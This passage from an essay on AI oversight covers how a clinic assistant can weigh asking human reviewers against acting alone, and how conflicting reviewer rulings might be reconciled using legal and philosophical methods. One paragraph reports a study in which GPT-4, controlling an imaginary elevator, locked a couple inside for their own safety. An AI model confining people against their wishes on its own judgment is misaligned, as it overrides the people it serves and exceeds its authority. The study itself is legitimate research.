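CILFIT concerns how much doubt there is, and leaves out how much a mistake would cost. A simple rule includes both. Let p be the probability that the assistant's best choice is wrong, L the cost of a wrong act, c the cost of the reviewers' time and d the cost of the delay. The assistant should ask when

p · L > c + d.

*Act or Escalate* (2026) derives the same rule in the form of a confidence threshold, counting only the person's labor as the cost of asking. The assistant asks when its confidence is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error. Any other threshold results in a higher average cost.

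In the clinic, suppose again that each reviewer is right 60 percent of the time and that they err independently. A's and B's votes cancel out, which leaves D's, so telling the doctor is right with a probability of 60 percent and p is 0.4. Suppose the danger is serious but distant, and that either mistake, a needless breach of confidence or a harmful silence, costs $2,000. (Dollars are a crude measure of such harms, and the clinic has to choose the figures.) Three reviewers spend 20 minutes each at $60 an hour, so c is $60, and a day's delay costs $40. Acting now has an expected cost of 0.4 × $2,000, or $800, while asking costs $100. At these figures, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 95 percent sure.

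This makes asking look too good, because it assumes that the answer will be right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies when a junior AI agent should hand a task to a senior one, replaces certainty with the senior's reliability, q. Just before the junior would otherwise act, it should ask if its confidence is below

q − (cost of asking) / L.

If three reviewers who discuss the case are right 80 percent of the time, the clinic's threshold for acting without asking falls from 95 to 75 percent. The assistant is 60 percent sure, so it should still ask. Asking lowers the chance of a wrong action from 40 to 20 percent, which saves $400 on average.

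One answer can also serve several patients. If m patients with the same factors are waiting, and e is the chance that the answer is wrong (here 0.2), the assistant should ask when

m · (p − e) · L > c + m · d.

The reviewers' time counts once, but the wait counts for every patient. The table keeps p at 0.4 and e at 0.2 and varies the other values.

| Case | Patients waiting | Cost of a wrong act, each | Total saved by asking | Reviewers' time plus delay | Better course |
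| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious but distant danger | 1 | $2,000 | $400 | $60 + $40 | Ask |
| Risk only just serious | 1 | $200 | $40 | $60 + $10 | Act |
| Risk only just serious | 10 | $200 | $400 | $60 + $100 | Ask |
| Danger tonight | 1 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $60 + $15,000 | Act |

For a risk that is only just serious, asking becomes worthwhile at three patients. The simpler rule would recommend asking even for one, since 0.4 × $200 is $80 and asking costs $70. An answer also helps patients who are likely to write next month, and they don't have to wait for it, so the formula understates the value of an answer for common conflicts. Higher stakes favor asking only if the harm isn't imminent. When the danger is tonight, a day's delay does more harm than a better answer prevents.

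In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a rule of this kind by having language models weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it would take the user to answer. They compared this method with fixed confidence thresholds in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Without tuning, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative, and its largest lead, 1.36 points of utility, came where questions placed a heavy burden on the user.

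An agent can also search for the answer before asking anyone. In a model from *When Should AI Agents Ask* (2026), the best number of failed searches before asking rises with the penalty for asking, from none at a penalty of 1.5 or less to one at 3, three at 8 and six at 60. The clinic's assistant should check whether it has overlooked a ruling that settles the matter. But if the reviewers really disagree, a long search would only add delay.

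A developer can measure how much asking questions helps an agent. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with five models and 6,750 task runs. The agents get either a full task description or a corrupted one, which in the shopping tasks contains conflicting requirements. Some agents with the corrupted description are allowed to ask a question, and others are not. Matched runs start from the same state and succeed only if they meet the original goal, so the difference in their success rates shows how much the questions helped.

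### Whom to ask, and what

If the rulings differ only because the danger was nearer in some cases than in others, the assistant can ask the patient how soon the new danger is. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether police data-sharing complies with EU rules and handles missing facts differently from conflicting rules. If no rule applies because the description lacks a fact, the system asks the user for the fact most likely to lead to a decision. If the rules that apply contradict each other, it records the conflict so that an expert can correct the rules. The researchers expect most contradictions to come from wrongly encoded rules or missing exceptions. That is plausible for statutes, but less so for rulings by reviewers with different values.

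If the patient's answer doesn't resolve the conflict, the assistant has to ask the staff, which can breach the patient's confidence. The assistant should therefore send the panel the factors and a summary without the patient's name, and the panel should not include the patient's own doctor.

What the assistant asks also matters. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with rough written rules for classifying what mathematics tutors say to students. Six language models applied the rules to 6,595 remarks, and the researchers used the remarks on which the models disagreed to get help from two education experts through three procedures. In the first, the experts edited rules that a model had rewritten. In the second, they answered general questions about the boundaries between categories. In the third, they classified 120 disputed remarks and explained each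 choice, and a model then revised the rules to fit.

Classifying cases with reasons worked best. Models using the resulting rules matched the experts' classifications 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the best version based on general questions, 57.8 percent for rules the same experts had refined by hand over six months, and 53.4 percent for the original rules. Classifying cases with reasons took each expert 2.8 hours. The experts always did it last, so practice may explain part of its lead. Still, the result suggests asking the clinic "Should the assistant pass on this message, and why?" rather than "How much does confidentiality matter?"

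Reviewers should also be free to reject both earlier verdicts. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators labeled 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety and disagreed on 489. Two of the researchers then reviewed every post and agreed on a final label. That label matched neither annotator's on 16.4 percent of the disputed posts. The researchers also changed 23.5 percent of the labels on which the annotators had agreed, mostly in a catch-all category. A clinic that reopens only conflicts would miss such errors.

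The assistant could go back to A, B and D separately, which takes little effort, but they may repeat themselves. A larger panel, like a court sitting en banc, reduces the effect of one person's unusual views but takes more people's time. The assistant could also ask a senior expert. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of cancer records, a senior blood specialist saw both doctors' answers side by side with their evidence and could decline to answer. Or the assistant could bring the two sides together.

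These options can be used in sequence, so that the most expensive people see the fewest cases. In the first two stages of *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, two annotators discussed each disagreement, and a senior researcher decided if they could not agree. In the third stage, three workers voted, and only 152 of 3,600 items (4.2 percent) had no majority and went to the senior researcher. With only two possible verdicts, three reviewers always produce a majority, so a clinic would have to escalate some two-to-one votes and would probably need its senior people more often.

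### What discussion resolves

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) compared discussion with reconsideration alone. Online workers decided whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Workers who disagreed discussed each case by text in two rounds, normally in groups of three with one dissenter. Each worker then chose an answer privately or marked the case "irresolvable". Two small comparison groups reconsidered without discussion. The 24 workers in one group looked at the cases again, and the 26 in the other also saw how others had answered.

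On the sentences with known answers, only the workers who discussed the cases became significantly more accurate. Seeing that others disagreed had no detectable effect, though the comparison groups were too small to rule out a modest one. After discussion, groups that had started out split two to one adopted the majority's answer only about half the time.

Groups were less likely to agree if members thought the case was a matter of taste, the definition was vague or the evidence was contradictory. When everyone in a group thought the case was a matter of taste, the odds of agreement were about a ninth as high as when nobody did. Groups that thought a case needed more expertise than they had were also more likely to agree on a wrong answer.

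Experts with detailed guidelines still did not resolve many of their disagreements. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann et al., 2019), 36 experts, in panels of three, classified the stages of sleep in recordings from twelve patients. They disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 half-minute segments. Each expert in turn then reviewed the disputed segments, saw the others' anonymous answers and reasons, and had to cite a rule from the guidelines. After all three had done so, 37 percent of the disagreements remained.

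The best predictor of an unresolved case was a dispute over one feature of the recording, slow brain waves. Differences in experience and location also made agreement less likely, but mattered much less. So people who share a list of factors can still disagree about whether a factor is present. If A thinks the fourth patient's risk is serious and B doesn't, their verdicts will differ even if they would weigh a serious risk the same way. Asking reviewers to mark each factor as well as the verdict would show these disagreements.

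Face-to-face discussion can produce more agreement, but that agreement may come from deference rather than persuasion. In Schaekermann, Law and colleagues' *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, three sleep technologists met to discuss 30 disputed segments with no time limit. They agreed on all 30, although they could declare a case irresolvable. The outcomes often differed from the majority vote, and they matched one technologist's original answers about as often as chance would predict. When the 2019 study's researchers tried in-person meetings, they saw discussions favor the most dominant members or those who seemed most expert, so they later hid everyone's identity. B is senior to A and D, so the clinic should probably have the three exchange reasons in writing, without names.

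Some disagreements disappear once people look at one another's answers. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, had three annotators describe what Reddit comments implied, and later had them re-examine their disagreements on 47 English comments. Depending on the question, all three had originally given the same answer for 34 to 82 percent of comments. After they corrected mistakes and accepted different answers that were equally correct, the figure was at least 72 percent on every question. In most of the remaining cases, they accepted the other reading as valid but still preferred their own. On each question, they fundamentally disagreed about no more than 9 percent of the comments. (The researchers had chosen comments on which the annotators already agreed about the basics, so the full set would probably look worse.)

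All of these people were deciding what something was or meant. Reviewers of AI behavior also have to decide whether an act was right, and they may well settle fewer of their disagreements, since people can leave a moral disagreement unresolved as "a matter of conscience", much as they do with "a matter of taste".

When reviewers do agree, the clinic should keep their discussion with the new ruling. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten non-specialist eye-care workers learned from their mistakes on hard images. Those who also saw the experts' discussions understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better than those who saw only their own errors.

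### What the assistant does while it waits

Courts have the same problem when a case will take months and one side may suffer in the meantime. A judge can order a stay, which suspends a decision until the court rules on it. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1/2026* (2026), a bulletin from an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, describes a request to Ireland's High Court from mussel farmers whose license the authorities had refused to renew. The court found that the farmers would lose a great deal while they waited and that money would not make up for it. It also found no good evidence that continued farming would gradually increase the risk to nearby protected sites. So the judge compared the harms of waiting without first deciding who was right about the license.

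The assistant can do the same. If it stays silent today, it can still tell the doctor tomorrow, but once it has told the doctor, it can't take that back. So if the danger is years away, silence is the better interim choice, even though two of the three rulings favor telling. But if the patient may come to harm tonight, the harm from silence could be just as irreversible, and much worse.

In the meantime, the AI can ask how soon the danger is, urge the patient to contact the doctor directly, give an emergency number, and explain that the staff are deciding whether the doctor should know. None of the three rulings forbids this. It should not promise secrecy, because the staff may decide to tell the doctor.

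The clinic should set a deadline in advance and specify what the assistant does if nobody answers by then. The assistant should keep its interim choice out of the case base, so that staying silent while it waits doesn't become a precedent.

### Limits of asking

Reviewers get tired and approve things without reading them. The Advocate General's complaint about the Court of Justice applies even more to a small clinic. An assistant that asked whenever strict voting gave no verdict would have asked about 31 percent of the earlier drug-stop cases. The ask-or-act rule helps because it accounts for reviewers' attention, so c should be higher when they are busy. Grouping similar conflicts into one question also helps, as does letting the answer bind later cases, the way the Court of Justice's answers do. Reviewers should also be able to decline questions, as the US Supreme Court does, as long as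 the assistant then has a default to follow.

A more serious worry is that the second answer may be no better than the first. If the assistant asks one new reviewer who is right 60 percent of the time, it gains nothing, because it was already 60 percent sure. Three new reviewers who vote without discussion are right about 65 percent of the time, which reduces the saving for the distant danger from $400 to about $100, roughly what asking costs. To be worth having, the second answer has to draw on new facts, different expertise, or the other side's reasons. The studies above suggest that discussion can help where a correct answer exists.

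If the dispute is about values, accuracy is the wrong measure. A new ruling can still be worth having, because the people responsible would have considered both views before choosing, which nobody did in January or March. But after an hour they may still disagree, and the clinic would then know only that it has a standing conflict.

Sometimes the assistant has to act before people can answer. It then has to take the interim course and ask afterwards, so that the answer at least helps the next patient. It is better to ask before anyone is waiting. The automatic check of new rulings suggested earlier would have let the reviewers settle the question in March, when a delay would have harmed no one.

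## Find a principle that reconciles the rulings

Before the clinic's reviewers argue about whether A or B was right, they could check whether both were. To do this, they would look for a reconciling principle, which is a rule or distinction under which rulings that seemed to conflict are all correct. If they find one, no reviewer has to change their ruling, and the assistant can apply the principle to messages no reviewer has seen.

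The best-known methods for finding such principles come from two American philosophers. Ronald Dworkin described one for judges, and John Rawls described one for anyone thinking about right and wrong.

### Dworkin's imaginary judge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretivist Theories of Law*, Dworkin's theory of law, called interpretivism, holds that legal rights and duties depend on the system of principles that best justifies a community's political practices. Those practices include past court decisions, so a judge whose precedents seem to conflict should ask which principle would justify all of them, or as many as possible.

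Dworkin called the underlying ideal integrity, meaning that a government should treat everyone according to one coherent set of principles. Suppose a legislature divided over abortion bans it for women born in even years and allows it for everyone else. Each side gets half of what it wants, but Dworkin expected nearly everyone to reject such a law, because no principle could justify treating the two groups differently. An assistant that followed A in odd weeks and B in even weeks would have the same fault.

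To illustrate the method, Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, who has unlimited time and ability. In Caputo's description, Hercules lists principles that could decide the case and discards any that don't fit most of the important precedents or that state no principle of justice. He checks the remaining principles against a wider range of the community's laws and decisions. If several still fit, he chooses the one that shows the legal record in the best moral light.

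Dworkin's main example was *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, an English case about a woman who suffered shock when she saw her injured family in the hospital after a car crash. Courts had already compensated people for shock suffered at the scene of an accident. One of the six principles Hercules considers is that people have a right to compensation for shock suffered at the scene, but not for shock suffered later. It fits those precedents, but Hercules rejects it because it gives no reason why the place should matter.

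When Hercules compares the surviving principles morally, he considers both what he thinks is just and what his community believes. These can conflict, so he needs a further principle to choose between them, such as following majority opinion except where basic rights are at stake. Dworkin conceded that judges develop their own versions of these priorities and that applying them is "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis", so two judges can follow the method carefully and still disagree.

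### Rawls's reflective equilibrium

Rawls called his method reflective equilibrium. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a person starts with considered judgments, those made when well informed, calm and with nothing to gain, and looks for general principles that account for them. Where a principle and a judgment disagree, the person may change either one, and keeps revising until the two agree. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, the person also considers rival principles and the arguments for them.

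Suppose the reviewers begin with the principle that a patient's request for confidentiality always decides the matter. This fits the March ruling but contradicts the January and February ones. The reviewers can either amend the principle or conclude on reflection that A and D were wrong.

Rawls suggested leaving out judgments that people make with hesitation. A clinic could do this by asking reviewers how sure they are. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that people will probably give up a shaky judgment during reflection anyway, so there is no reason to exclude it at the start.

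Rawls meant his method for one person reflecting alone. The political theorist Alice Baderin has proposed a public version, in which a theorist uses the public's judgments about particular cases but not its theories, since many people may have no consistent theory. An AI developer is in much the same position, with verdicts from reviewers and the job of finding the principle. But unless somebody takes the principle back to the reviewers, they never adjust their judgments to it, and half of the method is missing.

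People who start from different judgments can reach different reflective equilibria, and Rawls accepted that even one person might reach more than one. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments despite their expertise.

### Distinguishing a precedent

Few judges have time for either method. They usually deal with an awkward precedent by distinguishing it, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters.

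The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on precedent gives an example. A trustee wrongly gives away trust property, and a court rules that a recipient who paid nothing must return it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may rule that a recipient who relied on the gift in this way can keep it.

The later court must choose between following the precedent and distinguishing it. To distinguish it, the court must keep all the conditions of the earlier ruling and add to them, and the new ruling must still support the earlier result. The loan exception meets both requirements, because the first recipient had not borrowed against the property.

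Suppose B's March ruling means that the assistant should not pass on what patients ask it to keep confidential. A later reviewer could keep this rule but add an exception that the assistant should pass the information on when the danger is near. The March result would still stand if the danger then was years away.

It may be hard to tell what rule lies behind B's ruling, though. Judges seldom state the exact rule behind a decision, and when they do, their wording does not bind later courts. Later courts work out the rule from the facts and the reasoning, but a bare verdict comes with no reasoning.

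### Decisions as rankings of reasons

Horty's reason model turns distinguishing into a formal test. Along with the factors of a case, it includes the reason for the decision, which is the set of factors favoring the winner that the court relied on. This set need not include every factor in the winner's favor.

On this model, every decision ranks reasons. Take a case with factors X, which one side won for reason R. Let V be any set of factors that favor the loser, and W any set that favors the winner. The decision ranks W above V when

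V ⊆ X and R ⊆ W.

R outranks any reasons the loser could cite in that case, and so does any larger set that contains R. A later court may decide as it likes, as long as it does not reverse an earlier court's ranking of two reasons.

If a court relied on every factor that favored the winner, the model gives the same results as the a fortiori test. If it relied on only some of them, the precedent covers more cases. Suppose January's doctor had also asked to hear about serious risks, but A based the ruling only on the risk itself. The ruling would then also cover patients whose doctors had not asked.

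In the clinic's actual cases, each winning side had just one factor. In A and D, the serious risk (H) outweighed the request for confidentiality (C) and the threat to leave (P). In B, C outweighed H and the doctor's request (E). The rulings therefore rank H both above and below C.

### Adding no new contradiction

Horty's original test assumes a consistent case base. The clinic's case base stays inconsistent whatever the assistant does, so the test would forbid every decision. Horty suggested requiring only that a decision add no new inconsistency, and Canavotto worked out the consequences in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*.

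Canavotto's smallest example uses unnamed factors. It is easier to follow with facts from the tax disputes later in the same paper, in which a country wants to keep taxing someone who has moved abroad.

| Case | For the home country | For the taxpayer | Winner | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old case 1 | Short stay abroad, house at home | Job abroad | Home country | Short stay |
| Old case 2 | Short stay abroad | Job abroad, bank account abroad | Taxpayer | Job |
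| New case | Short stay abroad, house at home | Job abroad, bank account abroad | ? | ? |

The old cases contradict each other, since case 1 ranks the short stay above the job and case 2 does the opposite. If the court found for the new taxpayer because of the job alone, it would rank the job above the short stay and the house together. Case 1 ranks them the other way, and case 2 doesn't support that ranking because its taxpayer had no house at home. The decision would add a new contradiction, so the rule forbids it.

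The court adds no contradiction if it relies on the job and the bank account together, because no earlier court ranked that pair below anything. Similarly, it can rule for the home country because of the short stay and the house together, but not because of the short stay alone. So the court can decide either way, but it has to give a fuller reason than the earlier courts did.

Contradictory precedents can also force one answer in a new case. In another of Canavotto's examples, a taxpayer with a short stay and a job abroad loses because the stay was short. A second taxpayer, with the same facts plus a foreign bank account, wins because of the job. A third has the short stay, the job and a house at home. The home country must win, because the first case established that a job does not outweigh a short stay. The second case does not help the third taxpayer, because the second taxpayer had no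 house at home.

Canavotto proved that the rule always leaves at least one decision open. The rule forbids a decision exactly when some old case counts against it and none supports it. An old case counts against a proposed decision if it was decided the other way, its reason is present in the new case, and the reason now proposed was present in the old one. An old case supports a proposed decision if it was decided the same way, for a reason included in the proposed one, and the losing side in the old case had every factor that the opposing side has now.

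Suppose the rule forbids deciding for the home country, even when the court cites every factor on that side. Then some old case counts against that decision. The taxpayer won it for a reason that is present again now, although the home country had every factor in that case that it has now. That old case supports deciding for the new taxpayer, so the rule allows that decision.

A computer can check the rule quickly. With ten factors on each side, there are more than a million pairs of opposing reasons to compare. Canavotto's shortcut takes at most p + 2q comparisons, where p is the number of old cases that went against the proposed decision and q is the number that went the same way. For 1,000 evenly divided cases, that is at most 1,500 comparisons.

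At the clinic, the rule allows the assistant to tell the doctor or stay silent, because a ruling supports each act. To choose between them, Canavotto falls back on counting precedents, which brings back the majority vote. The rule keeps the conflict from spreading, but the assistant still has no reason to think that A or B was right.

### From factors to values

In *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, Bench-Capon and Sartor look for that kind of reason by asking why each factor counts. They use three old cases about wild animals. In *Pierson v Post*, a hunter was chasing a fox when someone else killed and took it, and the hunter lost the case. In *Keeble v Hickeringill*, a man who lured ducks to his pond to sell them sued someone who had scared them off with guns, and won. In *Young v Hitchens*, a fisherman was closing his nets around some fish when a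 rival sped in and caught them, and the fisherman lost.

None of the three plaintiffs had possession of the animals, which favors the defendant. In the duck and fish cases the plaintiff was earning a living. The duck catcher was also on his own land, while the rival fisherman was earning a living too.

Each factor serves a value. Requiring possession makes the law clearer and so discourages lawsuits. Protecting people on their own land serves property, and protecting a livelihood serves productivity. The duck case shows that productivity and property together outweigh discouraging lawsuits. In the fish case, ruling for either man would serve productivity, but ruling for the rival would also discourage lawsuits. This explains why the rival won and why the fish case doesn't contradict the duck case.

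Bench-Capon and Sartor call this building a theory. A lawyer infers from past decisions which factors outweigh others, uses those preferences to infer a ranking of values, and applies the ranking to new cases. Two lawyers may build different theories from the same cases, so they also need ways to compare theories.

In the clinic, A and D seem to rank safety above trust, and B seems to rank trust above safety. The basic model can't reconcile their rulings by how near the danger is, because near and distant dangers both concern safety, and the model represents only which values are at stake, not how much. Bench-Capon and Sartor describe an extension to features that come in degrees, which the clinic would need. If people still rank the values differently, Bench-Capon and Sartor regard the disagreement as a matter of politics and morality, which precedents can't settle.

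### A principle for the clinic

Suppose again that the danger was days away in January and February and years away in March. The reviewers could adopt the principle that the assistant should disclose a confidence only to prevent serious harm that is near. This principle fits all three rulings, and it requires the assistant to ask the fourth patient how soon the danger is.

The rulings may still conflict, depending on the reviewers' reasons. If A relied only on the seriousness of the risk, the reason model ranks H above C whether or not the danger is near, and A's ruling still contradicts B's. The contradiction disappears only if nearness was part of both A's and D's reasons, so somebody should ask them whether they would have ruled the same way if the danger had been years off.

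The new distinction also leaves more combinations of factors without a ruling. With the original four factors, 4 of the 16 possible combinations had conflicting rulings and 4 had none. With nearness as a fifth factor, there are 32 combinations and no conflicts, but 16 of them have no ruling. Each distinction narrows the precedents it reconciles, so a reviewer who distinguishes freely ends up with a consistent case base that rarely applies.

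The principle covers some combinations that nobody has ruled on. In four of the 16, the danger is near but minor and the patient asked for confidentiality, so under the principle the assistant should keep quiet. The principle is most likely to be wrong about these cases, because there are no rulings to check it against.

The US drug-stop data had a similar fault. The relevant factor, "Vehicle contents suggest drugs", was already on the list, but it covered both strong and weak evidence and needed to be split.

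A coarse factor isn't always a problem. In the animal cases, the single label "no possession" was enough to explain the results for hounds that had not caught up with the fox, ducks that nobody had shot and fish still swimming in the sea. If a court later gave weight to how close the nets were to closing, we would need to split the label.

Researchers could see the fault in the drug-stop factor because the courts' opinions described the evidence. The clinic can spot such faults only if it keeps the patients' messages, or good summaries of them, with the rulings.

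### Principles in AI training

Some developers already train models on written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using principles drawn at random from a list, and then trains on the revisions. A model also picks the better of two answers under one of the principles, and further training rewards the kind of answer it picks.

Caputo compares this to Dworkin's method. Pretraining, in which a model learns patterns from a huge body of text, is a little like Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, checking whether an interpretation fits past decisions. Training on principles is like choosing the interpretation that shows those decisions in the best moral light. The comparison is loose because Hercules rejects patterns that reflect no principle of justice, while pretraining takes in whatever patterns the text contains.

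Caputo recommends borrowing from Dworkin a small set of higher principles for balancing the others, and decided cases from varied settings for each principle. The higher principles would include protection for minorities, since models otherwise tend to reproduce majority views. In the clinic, "prevent serious harm that is near" would come with the three rulings and perhaps twenty more that show what counts as near.

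Caputo also discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who prefers low-level principles that stay close to decided cases. His example of the danger of broad principles is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilize people against their will. Justice Holmes drew an analogy to earlier cases, but Sunstein thinks the real argument was the public welfare, a principle so broad that it could justify almost anything. At the clinic, "do what is best for the patient" is also too broad, because it fits all three rulings but would also have fit their opposites.

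Models vary in how they read broad principles, as He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, showed. They gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary elevator and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. When a couple tried to go to the lobby during an epidemic lockdown, the model locked them in for their own safety. (It later let them out, on the ground that keeping them there would do more harm than good.)

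They then tested this on a larger scale. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude into rules and had five openly available models decide whether chatbot answers in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers should show a desire only for humanity's benefit, there was disagreement in more than 85 percent of conversations.

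Lawyers use conventions of interpretation, called canons, to limit such disagreements. He et al. wrote twelve instructions based on canons, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. They tested each instruction on the five rules that caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. Across the five rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction. Many instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

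In a second experiment they rewrote rules instead. One model applied each rule under all twelve instructions to simulate twelve readers. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement without changing the meaning much, as judged by seven people. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The table shows the average entropy over 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting. The rules are shortened.

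| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
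| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Small edits produced these large reductions, but the first three rules now require less. Readers can disagree about whether a cake recipe "opposes" torture, but they are unlikely to disagree about whether it promotes torture. Some of the gain probably comes from replacing a duty that ordinary answers seldom address with a ban they seldom break. Most of the seven annotators did not think the meaning had changed substantially. Still, He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent readings may not match what a rule's author intended.

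If the clinic rewrites its principle so that models apply it consistently, it can use a case base to check that the new wording still reproduces the reviewers' rulings. A version that every model reads the same way is no use if it makes A, B and D all wrong.

### Can enough distinctions reconcile anything?

A skeptic will say it is too easy to reconcile rulings this way. Any two cases differ somehow, as Schauer pointed out, so a determined reader can always find a distinction that makes both rulings right.

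The arithmetic supports the skeptic. Five yes-or-no features give 32 possible messages, and there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, ways to assign verdicts to all of them. The clinic's rulings fix only two of those verdicts, since January and February had the same features. About a billion complete sets of verdicts agree with every ruling. For any message the rulings don't cover, the verdict is to tell in half of these sets and to stay silent in the other half.

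A factor has to count in the same direction in every case, which leaves only 7,581 of the 4.3 billion sets of verdicts. All of those that agree with the rulings give the same answer for the fourth patient once the assistant knows how near the danger is.

The objection still applies to the choice of factors. Suppose the January and February patients lived alone, while the March patient lived with family. Living alone could count in favor of telling, since nobody at home would notice if the patient got worse. This factor reconciles the three rulings as well as nearness does. But if the fourth patient lives with family and the danger is near, the two principles give opposite answers, and the three rulings provide no reason to prefer either.

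Philosophers have had the same worry about reflective equilibrium. A principle might match someone's judgments only by accident, as a false scientific law can match a limited set of observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two proposed remedies, testing the principle on many more cases and looking for support independent of the judgments it was meant to explain. A clinic can use a version of each.

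The clinic should set some rulings aside before anyone looks for a principle, then test whether the principle predicts them. The most useful rulings for this are those on which the candidate principles disagree, such as patients in near danger who live with family. Suppose the nearness principle matches 16 of 20 such rulings. Coin tosses would do that well only 0.6 percent of the time. But if somebody has tried 100 unrelated, useless distinctions on the same 20 rulings, there is about a 45 percent chance that at least one matches 16 or more. The clinic therefore has to count its failed attempts or keep a second set of rulings in reserve.

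To test whether the reviewers accept the principle, the clinic could ask B whether telling would have been right in March if the danger had been days away, and ask A and D whether telling would have been wrong in their cases if the danger had been years away. If all three say yes, they probably agreed all along. If B still says that telling would have been wrong, nearness fits B's ruling but isn't the reason for it, and the conflict is real. The reviewers should answer separately and before they see the proposed principle, since people may go along with a flattering account of why they did something.

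A principle needs both to predict new rulings and to be acceptable to the reviewers. If B always works on Mondays, "keep quiet on Mondays" may predict new rulings very well, but no reviewer would accept it. All three reviewers might accept "do what is best for the patient", but it predicts nothing.

### Rulings that are simply wrong

Sometimes no good principle fits every ruling because one of the rulings was a mistake. Dworkin and Rawls both allow for this. Dworkin's ideal judge, Hercules, needs a principle that fits most of the important precedents, not all of them, and Rawls treated even firm judgments as open to revision.

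Courts are stricter because stare decisis usually binds them even to mistaken precedents, but they may still refuse to extend such a precedent by analogy. Lamond (2006), in *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, explains that a decision without a convincing rationale lacks what Dworkin called "gravitational force", a precedent's influence on cases it doesn't strictly cover. The clinic could likewise keep applying B's ruling to messages just like the one in March, without extending it to the fourth patient.

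Anyone can protect a favorite principle by dismissing contrary rulings as mistakes, just as they can by inventing distinctions, so both moves should count against a principle. Dismissing one ruling in three is drastic. If the clinic had 300 rulings and nearness explained only B's, it would be more reasonable to think B had made a mistake than to add a factor for one case. If nearness explained forty of them, the factor would be worth adding. Since a majority can easily mistake a minority's values for errors, someone should ask B before dismissing the ruling.

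### Building in one principle

Even a principle that passes both checks may be wrong. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, discusses this problem as normative uncertainty, which means not knowing what one ought to do even when one knows all the facts. For example, a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash might predict exactly who each maneuver would hurt, and its designers could still be unsure which maneuver it should choose.

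Designers often respond by picking a rule and building it in. Cox argues that this is a mistake, partly because it ignores the stakes. Suppose a developer is 60 percent confident in the nearness principle and 40 percent confident in a stricter one, that the assistant should never break a confidence. A patient's danger is near but only just serious. Silence is a small wrong under the nearness principle, say 1 point, while telling is a grave wrong under the strict one, say 10. Silence has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1, or 0.6, and telling has one of 0.4 × 10, or 4. An assistant with only the nearness principle would tell the doctor anyway. (Philosophers dispute whether one can compare wrongs across moral theories on one scale like this.)

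Cox's other objection is that picking one rule violates dominance, the requirement to choose an option that is at least as good on every view and better on some. Suppose the danger is a few days off, so the assistant has time to ask the patient's permission before telling the doctor. Asking first and telling the doctor at once are equally good under the nearness principle, but asking first is better under the strict principle because the patient might agree. Asking first is therefore the better choice overall, but an assistant that follows only the nearness principle has no reason to do it.

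Cox finds that human judges who respond rationally to uncertainty about what they ought to do will not generally be able to give an explanation that matches how they reached the decision. An assistant could have the same problem if it weighed both principles and then told the patient only that the danger was near.

The clinic can keep all the original rulings, along with any rival principles that explain them nearly as well, instead of committing to one principle. The assistant can act when the principles agree about a new message. If they disagree and the stakes are high, it can ask the reviewers a specific question, and their answer will also be evidence about which principle is right.

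## Leave the conflict standing

Cox's advice suits an assistant that must eventually choose between two principles. If the conflicting rulings apply to different people, the assistant may never have to choose. Suppose A and D work at a general clinic, and B works at an addiction clinic where some patients have lost jobs after word of their treatment got out. Each clinic could keep its own rulings. An assistant at A's clinic would pass the fourth patient's message to the doctor, and one at B's would keep it private.

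One argument for leaving the conflict in place is that the two clinics serve different people, who may rightly want different things from an assistant, so any single rule would be wrong for some of them. The other is that if the first ruling binds everybody and is wrong, it is wrong everywhere. A difference in values can justify separate rules permanently, but the risk of mistakes justifies them only until somebody finds out which rule is better.

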